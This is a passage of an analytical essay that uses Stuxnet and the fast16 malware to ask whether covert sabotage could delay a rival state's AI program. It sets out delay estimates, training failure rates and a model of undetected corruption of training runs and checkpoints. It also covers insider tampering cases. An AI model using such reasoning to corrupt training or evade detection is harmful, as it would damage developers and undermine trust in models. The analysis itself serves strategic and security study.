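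The United States and Israel wanted to slow Iran's uranium enrichment. The Americans also wanted to keep Israel from bombing the enrichment plant, because an attack could have started a regional war. The joint operation, called Olympic Games, gave Israel another way to hold Iran back and a reason to put off bombing.

Preparation took years and a lot of spying. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, writes that the exact methods and settings Iran used to control gas pressure weren't generally stored on computers. Engineers pass on much of this knowledge in person, so the attackers needed human sources as well as hackers. According to David Sanger of the *New York Times*, whose 2012 reporting is still the main account of the decision, the Americans tested the malware on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered, which had the same basic design as Iran's. Ralph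 Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, concluded from the malware that the attackers must also have built a full working cascade and run it on real uranium gas. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, so someone had to carry the malware inside. Slashdot's *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the US-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* excerpts a news report that identified the courier as a mole whom Dutch intelligence had recruited at the request of the CIA and its Israeli counterpart. The newspaper de Volkskrant later named him as Erik van Sabben. The Dutch government told the paper it had known he was working to sabotage Iran's program but not that a cyberweapon was involved, according to Dark Reading's *US, Israel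 Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024). Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, finds it more plausible that an undercover equipment installer brought the malware in than that an employee picked up a USB stick planted in a parking lot.

Albright and his coauthors suspected in 2010 that Natanz personnel had unknowingly brought in the malware on removable drives they had used with infected computers. Both accounts may be right, because the attackers used several versions over the years and could have delivered them in different ways.

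The early version of Stuxnet, active by late 2007, attacked centrifuges by raising the gas pressure inside them. The Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright founded, explains in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* that this version closed the valves on 110 of a cascade's 164 centrifuges. Gas could still enter but not leave normally, so the pressure where it entered could reach five times its usual level. At around that pressure, the gas begins to solidify and stick to the wall of the spinning rotor, which can throw the rotor off balance.

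If the attackers had let the pressure keep rising, they could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily from the wreckage. The malware monitored the pressure closely, and Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, infers from this that its designers wanted only to strain the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during an attack.

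In 2009 the attackers switched to a version that changed the rotors' speed. It commanded the centrifuges to spin for 15 minutes at close to the maximum speed their aluminum rotors could withstand. About 27 days later it commanded them to slow almost to a standstill for 50 minutes, then returned them to normal speed. After another 27 days the cycle began again. Albright and his coauthors caution that rotors take time to speed up or slow down, so they may not have reached either extreme before the commands ended.

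Stuxnet meanwhile sent the plant's operators and automatic safety systems false readings that showed the centrifuges working perfectly, according to *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace. The engineers could hear and see machines breaking but had no data to explain why. One participant in the operation told Sanger that the failures were meant to "make them feel they were stupid".

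A security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. Later versions spread much more aggressively than the first, and the malware had escaped from Iran. It infected more than 60,000 computers, over half of them Iranian. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, attribute the escape to a coding error. According to The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?*, the documentary *Zero Days* blames Israel for using the malware too aggressively. Langner Group's *To kill a centrifuge* describes the switch from attacking the centrifuges' pressure to attacking their speed as a change of tactics by attackers who had become less concerned about detection. The attackers may have accepted the greater risk to get faster results.

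### What the inspectors counted

IAEA inspectors regularly reported how many of the plant's centrifuges were working, though they couldn't see Stuxnet itself. The problems were concentrated in module A26, a hall with 18 cascades. Twelve of these were enriching uranium in June 2009, but only ten were by August and six by November. The inspectors' February 2010 report showed that Iran had disconnected all 1,804 centrifuges in 11 of the cascades.

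Albright and his coauthors concluded that about 1,000 centrifuges had broken and that Iran had replaced them in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 installed at its peak in November 2009, so it lost about 12 percent of them. The Cato Institute describes a loss of 980 centrifuges as a fifth of the total, which makes sense only if the total counts just the machines that were enriching. At a failure rate of 10 percent a year, up to 870 centrifuges would have broken in an ordinary year. Stuxnet therefore seems to have broken more centrifuges in a few months than would normally break in a year.

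Iran's production of low-enriched uranium still rose during the attack, from about 80 to 120 kilograms a month, according to the Cato Institute's account of IAEA figures. Iran had spare centrifuges and replaced broken ones quickly. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a digest of a Washington Post report, describes hundreds of new machines arriving even though sanctions prevented Iran from buying nuclear equipment openly.

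The recovery had weaknesses. In the months after February 2010, Iran had to feed more gas into its cascades for each kilogram of enriched uranium, which suggests that the cascades were running inefficiently. The plant also produced far less than its designers had intended. In November 2010, Iran briefly stopped all enrichment at Natanz. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, called the halt mysterious and asked whether Stuxnet was responsible. Iran may have stopped to repair damage or to remove the malware.

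It is also hard to prove that Stuxnet broke the 1,000 centrifuges. Iran might have built that hall's machines badly, although Albright and his coauthors note that this wouldn't explain why the machines took so long to fail. The institute also couldn't confirm that Natanz used the particular motor controls that the later version attacked. But the malware's speed settings closely matched the IR-1, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Stuxnet is the most likely explanation, though the exact number of centrifuges it destroyed is a guess.

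### Two years or none

According to early estimates, Stuxnet set Iran back by three to five years. Later estimates were much lower, and some experts doubted that it caused any delay.

| Expert | What the estimate concerns | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Langner Group | Time needed to clean up and recover | About two years |
| Albright and colleagues | The plant's growth and its output | Slower growth in 2010, but no delay in accumulating low-enriched uranium |
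| Lindsay | Military and political value | Limited, with no lasting setback |
| Slayton | The nuclear program as a whole | Less than three months |
| Barzashka (2013) | Enrichment performance and what Iran learned | No proven delay, and possibly a net benefit to Iran |

Langner's firm made its two-year estimate soon after Stuxnet was discovered, when nobody knew how Iran would respond. The firm assumed that Iran's computer security was so poor that scrapping every computer involved, including the contractors', would be safest. Iran didn't wait for a complete cleanup. In his 2013 history, Langner agreed that Stuxnet had not destroyed a large share of the centrifuges or greatly reduced output, but he kept the two-year estimate. He argued that destroying every working centrifuge at once wouldn't have caused a longer delay, because Iran could already mass-produce them.

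That argument explains why the attackers might have preferred slow damage, but it doesn't establish that the damage delayed Iran by two years. Langner would need to show that Iran would otherwise have reached some milestone two years sooner, and the inspectors' data contain no two-year gap. Sanger reported that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, although some officials were skeptical. The administration's officials had secret evidence, but they were also judging their own government's operation.

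In February 2011, Albright and his colleagues wrote that Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expected expansion and used up part of Iran's limited supply of centrifuges, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. But it hadn't stopped the program or even slowed the accumulation of low-enriched uranium. flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU* quotes them as saying that destroying centrifuges by cyberattack may be harder than people often believed.

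Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, looked at the same inspection data and was more dismissive. Barzashka's paper *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* called the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and judged the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. Datamation quotes the paper's conclusion that Stuxnet was "of net benefit to Iran", and that Iran increased its potential to build weapons while the world thought it had suffered a setback. The malware had also exposed weaknesses that Iran could then fix.

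The rise in production is good evidence against a large delay, but it doesn't prove that Stuxnet helped Iran. Without the attack, output might have risen faster, and Iran would have had 1,000 more centrifuges to install elsewhere. Barzashka's case for a net benefit depends on how much Iran learned from the attack and how much it falsely reassured Iran's enemies, and neither is easy to measure.

Jon Lindsay's article *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) treats Stuxnet as evidence that precise sabotage is difficult and mainly useful to states that are already powerful, and that it gives them only a modest additional advantage. The article focuses less on how long the attack delayed Iran.

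A rough calculation of lost output helps explain the lower estimates. In February 2010 Iran was feeding uranium into 17 cascades in module A24 and six in A26. Together they contained 3,772 centrifuges:

23 cascades × 164 centrifuges = 3,772 centrifuges

At 120 kilograms a month, each centrifuge produced about 32 grams a month. Assume that the 1,000 broken centrifuges would otherwise have enriched at that average rate, and that each was out of service for a year. Both figures are assumptions, and the second is probably generous for most of the machines. The loss would then be:

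1,000 centrifuges × 0.032 kg a month × 12 months ≈ 380 kg

Natanz made that much in a little over three months. If replacement took only six months, the loss falls to about 190 kilograms, or less than seven weeks of production.

The true loss could be larger or smaller. If all 1,804 disconnected centrifuges would otherwise have run for the whole year, Iran lost about 690 kilograms, nearly six months of output. But 12 of the hall's 18 cascades were already not enriching in November 2009, and fewer than half of the plant's installed centrifuges were enriching that winter, so some of the broken machines might have stood idle anyway. Only very favorable assumptions turn these figures into a loss of half a year, and no plausible assumptions turn them into a loss of two years.

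### The price of a short delay

Estimates of Stuxnet's cost vary even more widely. Langner's firm put development at around $10 million, while de Volkskrant reported $1 billion, a figure that Cluley noted was mentioned almost in passing. Slayton estimates that it cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimates differ largely because they include different things. Writing the software could cost far less than finding out how Natanz worked, and Slayton identifies intelligence as the main expense.

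Iran probably spent only tens of millions of dollars on its defense. Slayton compares this with the attackers' spending to dispute the common belief that attackers always have the advantage in cyberspace. But in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton estimates that each side valued Iran's nuclear program at on the order of $10 billion a year, far more than either side spent. Slayton emphasizes that these are order-of-magnitude estimates made after the fact.

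If the operation cost $300 million and each day of delay was worth 1/365 of that $10 billion, it would have paid for itself after 11 days of delay. At $1 billion, it would have needed 37 days, still less than Slayton's upper limit of three months. Even a short delay might therefore have justified the expense for a government that badly wanted time.

However, a day of delay probably isn't always worth the same amount. Six weeks might be invaluable if they let negotiators finish an agreement, but worthless if Iran was still years from a bomb. The sum also omits the consequences of being caught. Slayton thinks Stuxnet probably strengthened Iran's determination to enrich uranium and encouraged it to develop its own offensive and defensive cyber forces. Iran has since used such forces against the United States, so some of Stuxnet's consequences fell on organizations that had nothing to do with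 the decision.

### Making a rival doubt its own engineers

Stuxnet's effect on Iranian officials may have mattered more than the machines it broke. Vićić and colleagues describe how officials, unable to explain the failures, blamed one another, shut down large groups of centrifuges and fired scientists. Hidden sabotage can make a government underestimate its project's chance of success.

Their mathematical model shows how this could strengthen sanctions. Suppose a government values a successful program at 100 and must bear sanctions worth 40 to pursue it. If it thinks the program has a 60 percent chance of success, the expected value is 60, so it continues. Secret sabotage then causes a string of failures, and the government lowers its estimate to 30 percent. The expected value falls to 30, so it gives up without ever finding out about the attack.

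The method depends on the victim not suspecting sabotage. A government that expects sabotage will blame some of its failures on foreign hackers and lose less confidence in itself. In the extreme case, the attacker gains nothing compared with a world in which such sabotage is impossible, but must continue because the victim has already allowed for sabotage and would read a run of successes as proof of exceptional skill. Most of the benefit from undermining Iran's confidence should have disappeared when Iran learned about Stuxnet in 2010, because its leaders could then reinterpret years of embarrassing breakdowns as the work of two of the world's best intelligence services.

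An older piece of malware, fast16, took this approach further. Its main components date from 2005, about two years before the first known use of Stuxnet. In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne reported in *fast16* that the malware altered the results of high-precision engineering software. It also spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine would probably get the same wrong answer.

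Symantec, another security company, identified the target more precisely in May. According to Symantec's *Fast16* (2026), the malware interfered with two programs that engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions, among other things. It acted only when a simulation included a high-explosive detonation and the material inside reached a density that uranium reaches only when compressed in a nuclear bomb. It then sharply lowered the reported pressure, in some cases to a tenth of the correct figure or less. A bomb designer could have rejected a design that worked or wasted months looking for a mistake that wasn't there.

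Fast16's developers kept up with their victims' software, writing separate changes for as many as ten versions of the simulation program. They seem to have covered one older version only after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users may have noticed something odd and gone back to software they trusted, in which case the attackers responded by targeting the older version too. Symantec doesn't know how the users reacted, but it believes that the malware probably delayed and disrupted their work.

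The evidence about who made fast16 is weaker. Its name appears in a leaked NSA list of instructions for American operators on how to respond to other hacking tools they might find on a target's computer. For fast16 the advice was "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelOne also notes that public reports have linked one of the simulation programs to Iran's suspected weapons research. In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) judges that fast16 was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and accepts that the attackers used it against Iran. Neither company has identified a specific victim.

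Fast16 shows that a state could secretly corrupt calculations as early as 2005, which makes it a closer precedent for an attack on a training run than Stuxnet's broken centrifuges. It stayed out of public view for about two decades. But nobody knows what happened to the people who used the altered software, so Fast16 provides no estimate of how long such an attack would delay a program.

### Who ordered it

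President George W. Bush had few good options against Iran in 2006. European allies disagreed about sanctions because of the cost to their own economies. Bush had falsely accused Iraq of rebuilding its nuclear program, so he had little credibility when publicly accusing another country of pursuing one. Some advisers favored bombing Iran, and Israel might do so without American approval.

By Sanger's account, intelligence officials and General James Cartwright proposed the cyberattack to Bush. Cartwright had set up a small cyber unit inside US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. The NSA then developed the malware with Unit 8200, the signals intelligence branch of the Israeli military. The Americans valued the unit's skill and its information about Natanz, and they also wanted to involve the Israelis deeply enough to discourage them from bombing Iran.

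President Barack Obama, a Democrat, inherited the operation from his Republican predecessor, George W. Bush, in 2009 and continued it. Obama told aides that if it failed, sanctions and diplomacy wouldn't have time to work and Israel might attack. When Stuxnet escaped from Iran in 2010 and the operation's secrecy began to fail, Obama asked whether to end it and decided to continue.

US Cyber Command could not have started Stuxnet, because the Pentagon created the command in 2009, roughly three years after Bush began looking for options and two years after the early version was active. Its first commander, Keith Alexander, was presumably involved earlier as director of the NSA. Stuxnet is therefore poor evidence that cyber commands push reluctant presidents into sabotage.

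Some of the push for Stuxnet may have come from the military. Cartwright was a general with a new cyber unit and an idea for using it, and Unit 8200 belongs to the Israeli army. But the president was already looking for an option between bombing and doing nothing when the idea reached him, and civilian intelligence services found the courier and supplied much of the information. Stuxnet looks more like a response to a president's request for options than the result of a military campaign for permission to attack.

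Israeli pressure mattered at least as much as any American organization's enthusiasm. The United States was trying to influence Israel as well as Iran, and it might have valued Stuxnet even if the malware had hardly slowed enrichment, as long as Israel believed it was working. That gives officials another reason to exaggerate its success. *Stuxnet, revisited (again)* (Aanonsen, 2025) traces how Stuxnet helped establish the idea that cyber operations have strategic value. That reputation may influence a future president more than the records of Iran's uranium production do.

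### From sabotage to open war

Carnegie Endowment research classes Stuxnet as preventive force, along with Israel's 1981 air raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear site. The raid delayed Saddam Hussein's plans, but Iraq continued its program in secret. Iran also continued its program after Stuxnet. By November 2013, when it accepted temporary limits on enrichment in return for some sanctions relief, it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice its peak before the 2010 setback.

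In 2015 Iran and six major powers reached a fuller agreement that restricted Iran's enrichment for years. Stuxnet may have helped by giving sanctions more time to hurt, as Obama had hoped. Vićić and colleagues use the negotiations to show how hidden sabotage can support open pressure. But their own model makes it hard to give Stuxnet much credit, because Iran had known about the sabotage for three years when it accepted the first limits, and its program was by then larger than ever. Sanctions on Iran's oil and banks are a simpler explanation.

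President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned its limits. Sabotage resumed in cruder forms. An explosion damaged a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz in 2020, and the plant lost power in April 2021. News reports collected by Law in Action discuss whether Israel had destroyed centrifuges simply by cutting their power. Within days of the blackout, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, much closer to weapons grade than before.

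In June 2025 Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in. FDD's *Assessing the U.S. Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Facilities* (2025) called the U.S. strikes the first direct American military action against the program and said that "the shadow war is over". The war also killed almost 20 Iranian nuclear scientists, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*.

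The bombing did far more damage than Stuxnet had. Israel National News reported that Albright's team afterward found that, for the first time in over 15 years, Iran had "no identifiable route" to making weapons-grade uranium in its centrifuge plants. But the IAEA estimated that Iran had already accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and after the strikes inspectors could no longer verify where it was. In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, with cyber forces in support. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes an assessment by Albright's institute, which found that strikes had ruined more facilities and killed more people central to Iran's nuclear work.

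Sabotage replaced bombing only for a time. Fifteen years passed between Stuxnet's discovery and the American strikes, but Stuxnet can account for very few of those years. The 2015 agreement did much more to limit the program, and American opposition to an Israeli attack also mattered. The strongest case for Stuxnet is that it helped persuade Israel to wait during the first years, before sanctions tightened and talks became possible. This is plausible but hard to test, because Israeli leaders had other reasons to hesitate, including disagreement among their security chiefs.

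Bombing wasn't a permanent solution either. Less than a year after the strikes of June 2025, the same two countries decided they needed to bomb Iran again.

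## Whether sabotage would work against an AI program

Stuxnet broke machines that Iran could replace within months. Most of what an AI laboratory makes is information, which its engineers can copy quickly and cheaply, so an AI program should recover from most kinds of damage even faster. The exception is damage that nobody notices, because the engineers may copy it along with the information.

| Feature | Natanz around 2009 | A leading country's AI program |
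|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | One main enrichment plant | Several companies, each with several data centers |
| Spare capacity | Thousands of installed centrifuges that weren't enriching, plus spares | Chips that serve customers or run experiments, which a company can switch to training |
| Saved work | Uranium already enriched | Copies of the partly trained model, the data and the code |
| Time to replace equipment | Months for about 1,000 centrifuges | Minutes for one failed server; possibly many months for thousands of advanced chips |
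| Knowledge that survives | Engineers' experience and a design Iran could build itself | Researchers' experience, records of experiments and published methods |

The number of sites may matter most. Slowing Natanz slowed almost all of Iran's enrichment, but no single site is as central to an AI program. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, counts at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, the most advanced of their time. Few of them are close to the lead, but a saboteur who ruined one company's training run would still have to slow its competitors.

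Nuclear and AI programs both keep most of their finished work when equipment fails. Uranium stays enriched when a centrifuge breaks, which is partly why Iran's stock kept growing during the attack. An AI laboratory can likewise resume training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. But while inspectors can weigh and test uranium, no engineer can see at a glance whether someone has altered a few of the billions or trillions of numbers in a checkpoint.

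An AI laboratory that lost thousands of chips might wait longer for replacements than Iran did for centrifuges. Iran mass-produced its own centrifuges, but very few companies can make the best AI chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block the supply for months or years. Blocking a rival's chip supply is hardly covert, though, and no one has publicly documented a cyberattack that destroyed large numbers of advanced chips. Malware that only disrupts the chips' computations wouldn't force the laboratory to replace them.

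### Outages happen every day

An AI program is in one respect more fragile than Natanz was, where most centrifuges kept spinning when one broke. A large training run usually has thousands of chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) working in lockstep, and one failure can stop them all. According to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modeling the performance of training systems, Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours.

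Laboratories have had to become very good at recovering from interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training despite hundreds of interruptions, 78 percent of them caused by hardware. Software often found the faulty machine and restarted the job without human help.

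Recovery gets harder as the number of chips grows. With 100,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers expected a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting all the chips took 10 minutes, which left only 44 percent of the time for training. The engineers then divided the chips into groups so that one group could recover while the others kept working. This reduced the stall after each failure to 3 minutes and raised the share of useful time to about 80 percent.

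A failure also erases the work done since the last checkpoint. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, gives a small example that combines measurements from a real run with two simulated failures. Restarting in the ordinary way took 150 seconds each time. Steps took about 2 seconds each, so a failure 18 steps after the last checkpoint lost less than a minute of work, while one 2,366 steps after it lost 82 minutes.

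These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a saboteur could delay a training run by making chips fail more often, one of the quiet methods on the escalation ladder of Hendrycks and colleagues. Suppose a run needs 90 days when failures come every 18 minutes and each stops work for 3 minutes. If the saboteur caused 50 percent more failures, or one every 12 minutes, the share of useful time would fall from 83 to 75 percent, and the run would take ten days longer. The engineers would also have 40 extra failures a day to investigate. When Meta's team deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made jobs hang, its diagnostic tool identified the faulty server 97.8 percent of the time.

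In a Beijing case from September 2024, an engineer at a company that used AI to make short dramas ran a command that deleted 89 terabytes of models and training data over 17 hours, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. He wanted to free up space for private jobs. The deletion halted the company's AI research, but repairing the damage cost only about 204,000 yuan (less than $30,000) in labor and computing. 北京新闻's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026) reports that he called it an accident and that prosecutors disproved this partly with messages from his phone. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison.

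That was a small company, and a state would presumably do more damage than one engineer looking for disk space. Hardware faults also mostly come a few at a time, whereas an attacker could try to cause many at once. Meta's failure rates therefore show that a laboratory's staff practice recovering from interruptions every day, but not that they could easily recover from a planned attack. Iran's centrifuge engineers could not practice recovery nearly as well, because they had no idea why their machines were breaking.

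### Corruption takes longer to find

Hidden errors took Meta's engineers much more effort than crashes did. In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions involved faulty numbers, including silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting a fault. The team traced all 37 to seven machines, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion weights suddenly jumped to absurd values.

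Nobody was trying to hide those errors, and some were enormous. A saboteur would choose less obvious changes, so an investigation could take weeks or months. Salpekar and colleagues also built a test that repeats a calculation and compares the results to find machines that occasionally make mistakes. Such tests probably make tampering harder too, although Meta designed them to catch accidental errors.

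The best-known allegation of deliberate tampering with AI training concerns an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance says the intern was unhappy with how it allocated resources and altered code in a model-training project in June and July 2024. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) says the company dismissed the intern in August. If those dates are right, the tampering lasted at most about two months before the company dealt with it.

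The damage is disputed. Social media posts claimed that the intern had disrupted more than 8,000 GPUs and cost ByteDance tens of millions of dollars. Some added that the intern had attended meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing (Rogelberg 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). ByteDance called the figures "seriously exaggerated" and said that its large models and commercial projects were unaffected. It still sued the intern for 8 million yuan, or $1.1 million (Mo and Goh 2024, *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case*). No court ruling on the claim seems to be public.

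ByteDance had reason to play down the harm when addressing investors and customers, but less reason to do so in a claim for damages. Its two accounts are compatible if the tampering wasted weeks of one team's work and barely affected the rest of the company. The intern started with legitimate access and knowledge of the project. A foreign intelligence service would have to acquire both, and then identify which of a large company's many projects mattered.

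Some features of AI development make slow corruption difficult to sustain. Engineers constantly monitor a training run and periodically test the model on questions with known answers. They can also train a small model first to predict how the large one should behave. These checks would probably reveal damage that makes the model much worse, and damage too slight to detect may not slow the rival much. Some damage could be serious enough to matter and still escape notice, especially since engineers expect some large runs to disappoint, but a saboteur would have to achieve it with little chance to practice.

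### When builders stop trusting their own model

A government may hesitate to use a model in war if it suspects an enemy has tampered with it, even if the model performs well. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim that it had. American officials might then avoid using the models for sensitive work, including the military uses that would give the United States its advantage.

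A false claim would be easy to make, but it would end any secrecy about who was responsible. It would also need convincing evidence, such as details that only an intruder could know. After a few empty claims, the Americans would start to ignore them. A real intrusion that the company discovers itself may be more effective, because the company then has to work out what the intruders changed and can't easily prove that they changed nothing.

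The company loses the work it has done since the last copy it trusts. If that copy is from last week, it loses a week. If it can't rule out that the intruders were there from the beginning, it may have to start again, even though the existing model might be sound. The military might insist on a restart while the company keeps selling the existing model to the public.

Distrust wouldn't necessarily slow the research, because a laboratory could keep using a suspect model to write code if someone checked the code. It would be more reluctant to let the model design its successor, since hidden flaws might pass from one generation to the next. A government that feared an intelligence recursion might therefore gain a little time just by making its rival check every step.

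### A simple model of delay

The delay to a training run can be written as a sum:

delay = time to detection + earlier work lost + repair

The first term is the time from the start of the sabotage to its discovery, assuming the run achieves nothing useful in between. The second is the sound work that the engineers did before the sabotage began but must repeat because the last copy they trust predates that work. The third is the time needed to find the cause, remove it and restart.

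The numbers in the next table are invented and chosen to favor the attacker. The outage takes ten days to repair. The corruption goes unnoticed for a month and a half, much longer than Meta's investigations lasted. The engineers can't tell exactly when the corruption began, so they go back to a copy from 15 days before it did.

| | Visible outage | Undetected corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | 1 hour | 45 days |
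| Earlier work lost | 3 hours | 15 days |
| Repair | 10 days | 20 days |
| Total delay | About 10 days | 80 days |
| What remains of a five-month (150-day) lead | About 140 days | 70 days |

Corruption delays the run eight times as long as the outage does, mostly because no one notices it. But even corruption leaves the rival more than two months ahead. To meet Delaney's standard of a six-month delay, it would have to go unnoticed for 145 days if the other terms stayed the same.

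Few training runs last that long. When a run ends, the engineers test the model, and if it is mediocre they try something else, whether or not they suspect sabotage. One corrupted run therefore delays the program by roughly the length of the run plus the time the repair takes, unless the saboteur can corrupt the next run too. The program could lose more if the engineers blamed a method that works and abandoned it. Fast16 may have had this effect on bomb designers.

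The rival's other laboratories can reduce the loss, whereas Iran had no second enrichment program to take over from Natanz. Suppose China sabotages the leading American company and delays it by 80 days. If the second-best company is 30 days behind, the United States loses only 30 days of its lead, because the second company takes over after that. China would have to delay both companies, and perhaps a third, to gain more.

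The value of a delay also depends on its timing. If American AI systems were already doing research at ten times the human pace, stopping them for 80 days would give Chinese researchers 80 days of work at the ordinary pace, which the Americans could match in eight days once they restarted. If neither country had reached that stage and China expected to reach it within 80 days, the same delay might decide which got there first. Sabotage could therefore help most just before a recursion begins, though the saboteur would probably be least certain then that one was coming.

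### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a security scholar at ETH Zürich, gives reasons to doubt the delay model's assumption that the attack goes as planned. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* classifies cyber operations as a form of subversion, which means harming an adversary by secretly exploiting weaknesses in its own systems. Each task in such an operation limits what hackers can achieve. They have to find a weakness in a system that someone else designed, exploit it and gain control of the system without being noticed, and keep that control until they have produced the effect they want.

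He measures effectiveness by three qualities. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects. Intensity is how badly the operation harms each target and how many targets it affects. Control is the attackers' hold on the target's systems and their ability to produce only the effects they intend. Improving one tends to worsen the other two, so attackers can maximize two at most.

Attackers who hurry have less time to study the system, so they make more mistakes and the victim is more likely to discover the attack. If they want a larger effect, they need to get into more systems, and each one is another chance to be caught. Greater control requires more preparation and usually a narrower attack. Maschmeyer points to the Morris Worm of 1988, which was meant to map the early internet harmlessly but copied itself so much that it disrupted computers across the network. Stuxnet also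 spread well beyond Natanz before it was discovered.

Sabotage meant to change who wins the AI race would need all three qualities: speed because the rival may finish soon, intensity because a short delay at one company achieves little, and control because the attack is supposed to stay hidden and not start a war. Maschmeyer (2022) later wrote that cyber operations tend to become less effective "the more important and urgent the strategic goals are". Few goals are more important or urgent than stopping a rival from acquiring decisive AI.

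The theory's main test is the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, where Maschmeyer studied five major disruptive cyber operations. He chose it because a leading cyber power was attacking a much weaker neighbor over many years, so the trade-offs should have mattered least there, but he found that they still limited the operations. An AI laboratory differs from the Ukrainian targets, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. Lax security would help an attacker get in quickly, but the attacker would still have to work out how to ruin a training run without anyone noticing.

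Healey (2022), the veteran of the early US cyber command quoted earlier, objected that the theory ignores several key factors. One way around the trade-off is to prepare early. A state that has quietly spent three years inside a rival's networks can act within days when a crisis comes. Volt Typhoon seems to be preparing this way against American infrastructure.

Early preparation probably works less well against AI laboratories than against power companies. Utilities keep the same equipment for decades, and Natanz ran the same type of centrifuge for years. An AI laboratory may replace its chips, training software and model designs within a couple of years, so an attack designed for this year's model may not work on the next. Fast16's developers had to keep adapting it to different versions of one engineering program, even though that program changed slowly compared with an AI company's software.

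American cyber forces also seem poorly organized for speed. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that Cyber Command consistently favors control and intensity, so operations that could help within hours take weeks or months. It attributes this to the patient culture that the command inherited from the NSA. That culture would suit a slow campaign of corruption, but it would be a serious handicap if a president learned that a rival would start a recursion in about a month.

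### Knowing when to strike and whether it worked

A saboteur must also know when to act. Arnold argued in August 2025 that this requirement is the main weakness of MAIM, because states can't observe one another's progress well enough. They could miss a breakthrough, or mistake harmless activity for one. In his example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages a project that was only going to provide ordinary cloud computing.

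Arnold gives several reasons for expecting such mistakes. Chips and data centers are the easiest things to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which satellite photographs don't show. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials of two American administrations said they were surprised. A breakthrough may also come too fast for spies to report, or at one of many laboratories they aren't watching closely. Governments that expect sabotage also have good reason to make their programs look less advanced than they are.

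Fear could make these errors more dangerous. If each side thinks the other will attack once it gets close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack earlier, on weaker evidence. Spying might not reduce this fear, because a spy who learns how advanced a model is can often steal the methods behind it.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would fear one another's projects and be just as badly informed even if no one had proposed a deterrence regime, and that MAIM at least includes proposals, such as inspections, that would inform them better. They also reject the worry that a recursion would be over before anyone could react, because most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months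 to years.

The reply is convincing as a defense of their advice. A world with inspections would be safer than one without, and critics of MAIM haven't shown that states would have better information if they stopped thinking about sabotage. But the reply doesn't support the prediction that sabotage would work. A government without inspections has to decide when to attack using the information it has, and bad information makes a successful attack less likely, whoever is to blame for it. If inspections were good enough to reveal a dangerous project, the government might not need to attack in secret.

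A saboteur may not know that an attack has succeeded. Experts still disagree about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program, even though inspectors were counting the centrifuges, and AI companies have no comparable inspections. Outsiders would see that a new model was late, but companies postpone models for many reasons, and a government might keep its most advanced model secret.

A saboteur that kept spying on the laboratory might learn more about whether the attack had worked, unless the attack ended its access. Without that access, its leaders would have to guess. They might needlessly turn to something more violent if they wrongly thought the attack had failed, and they would relax while the rival's program continued if they wrongly thought it had succeeded.

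### Delaney's three claims

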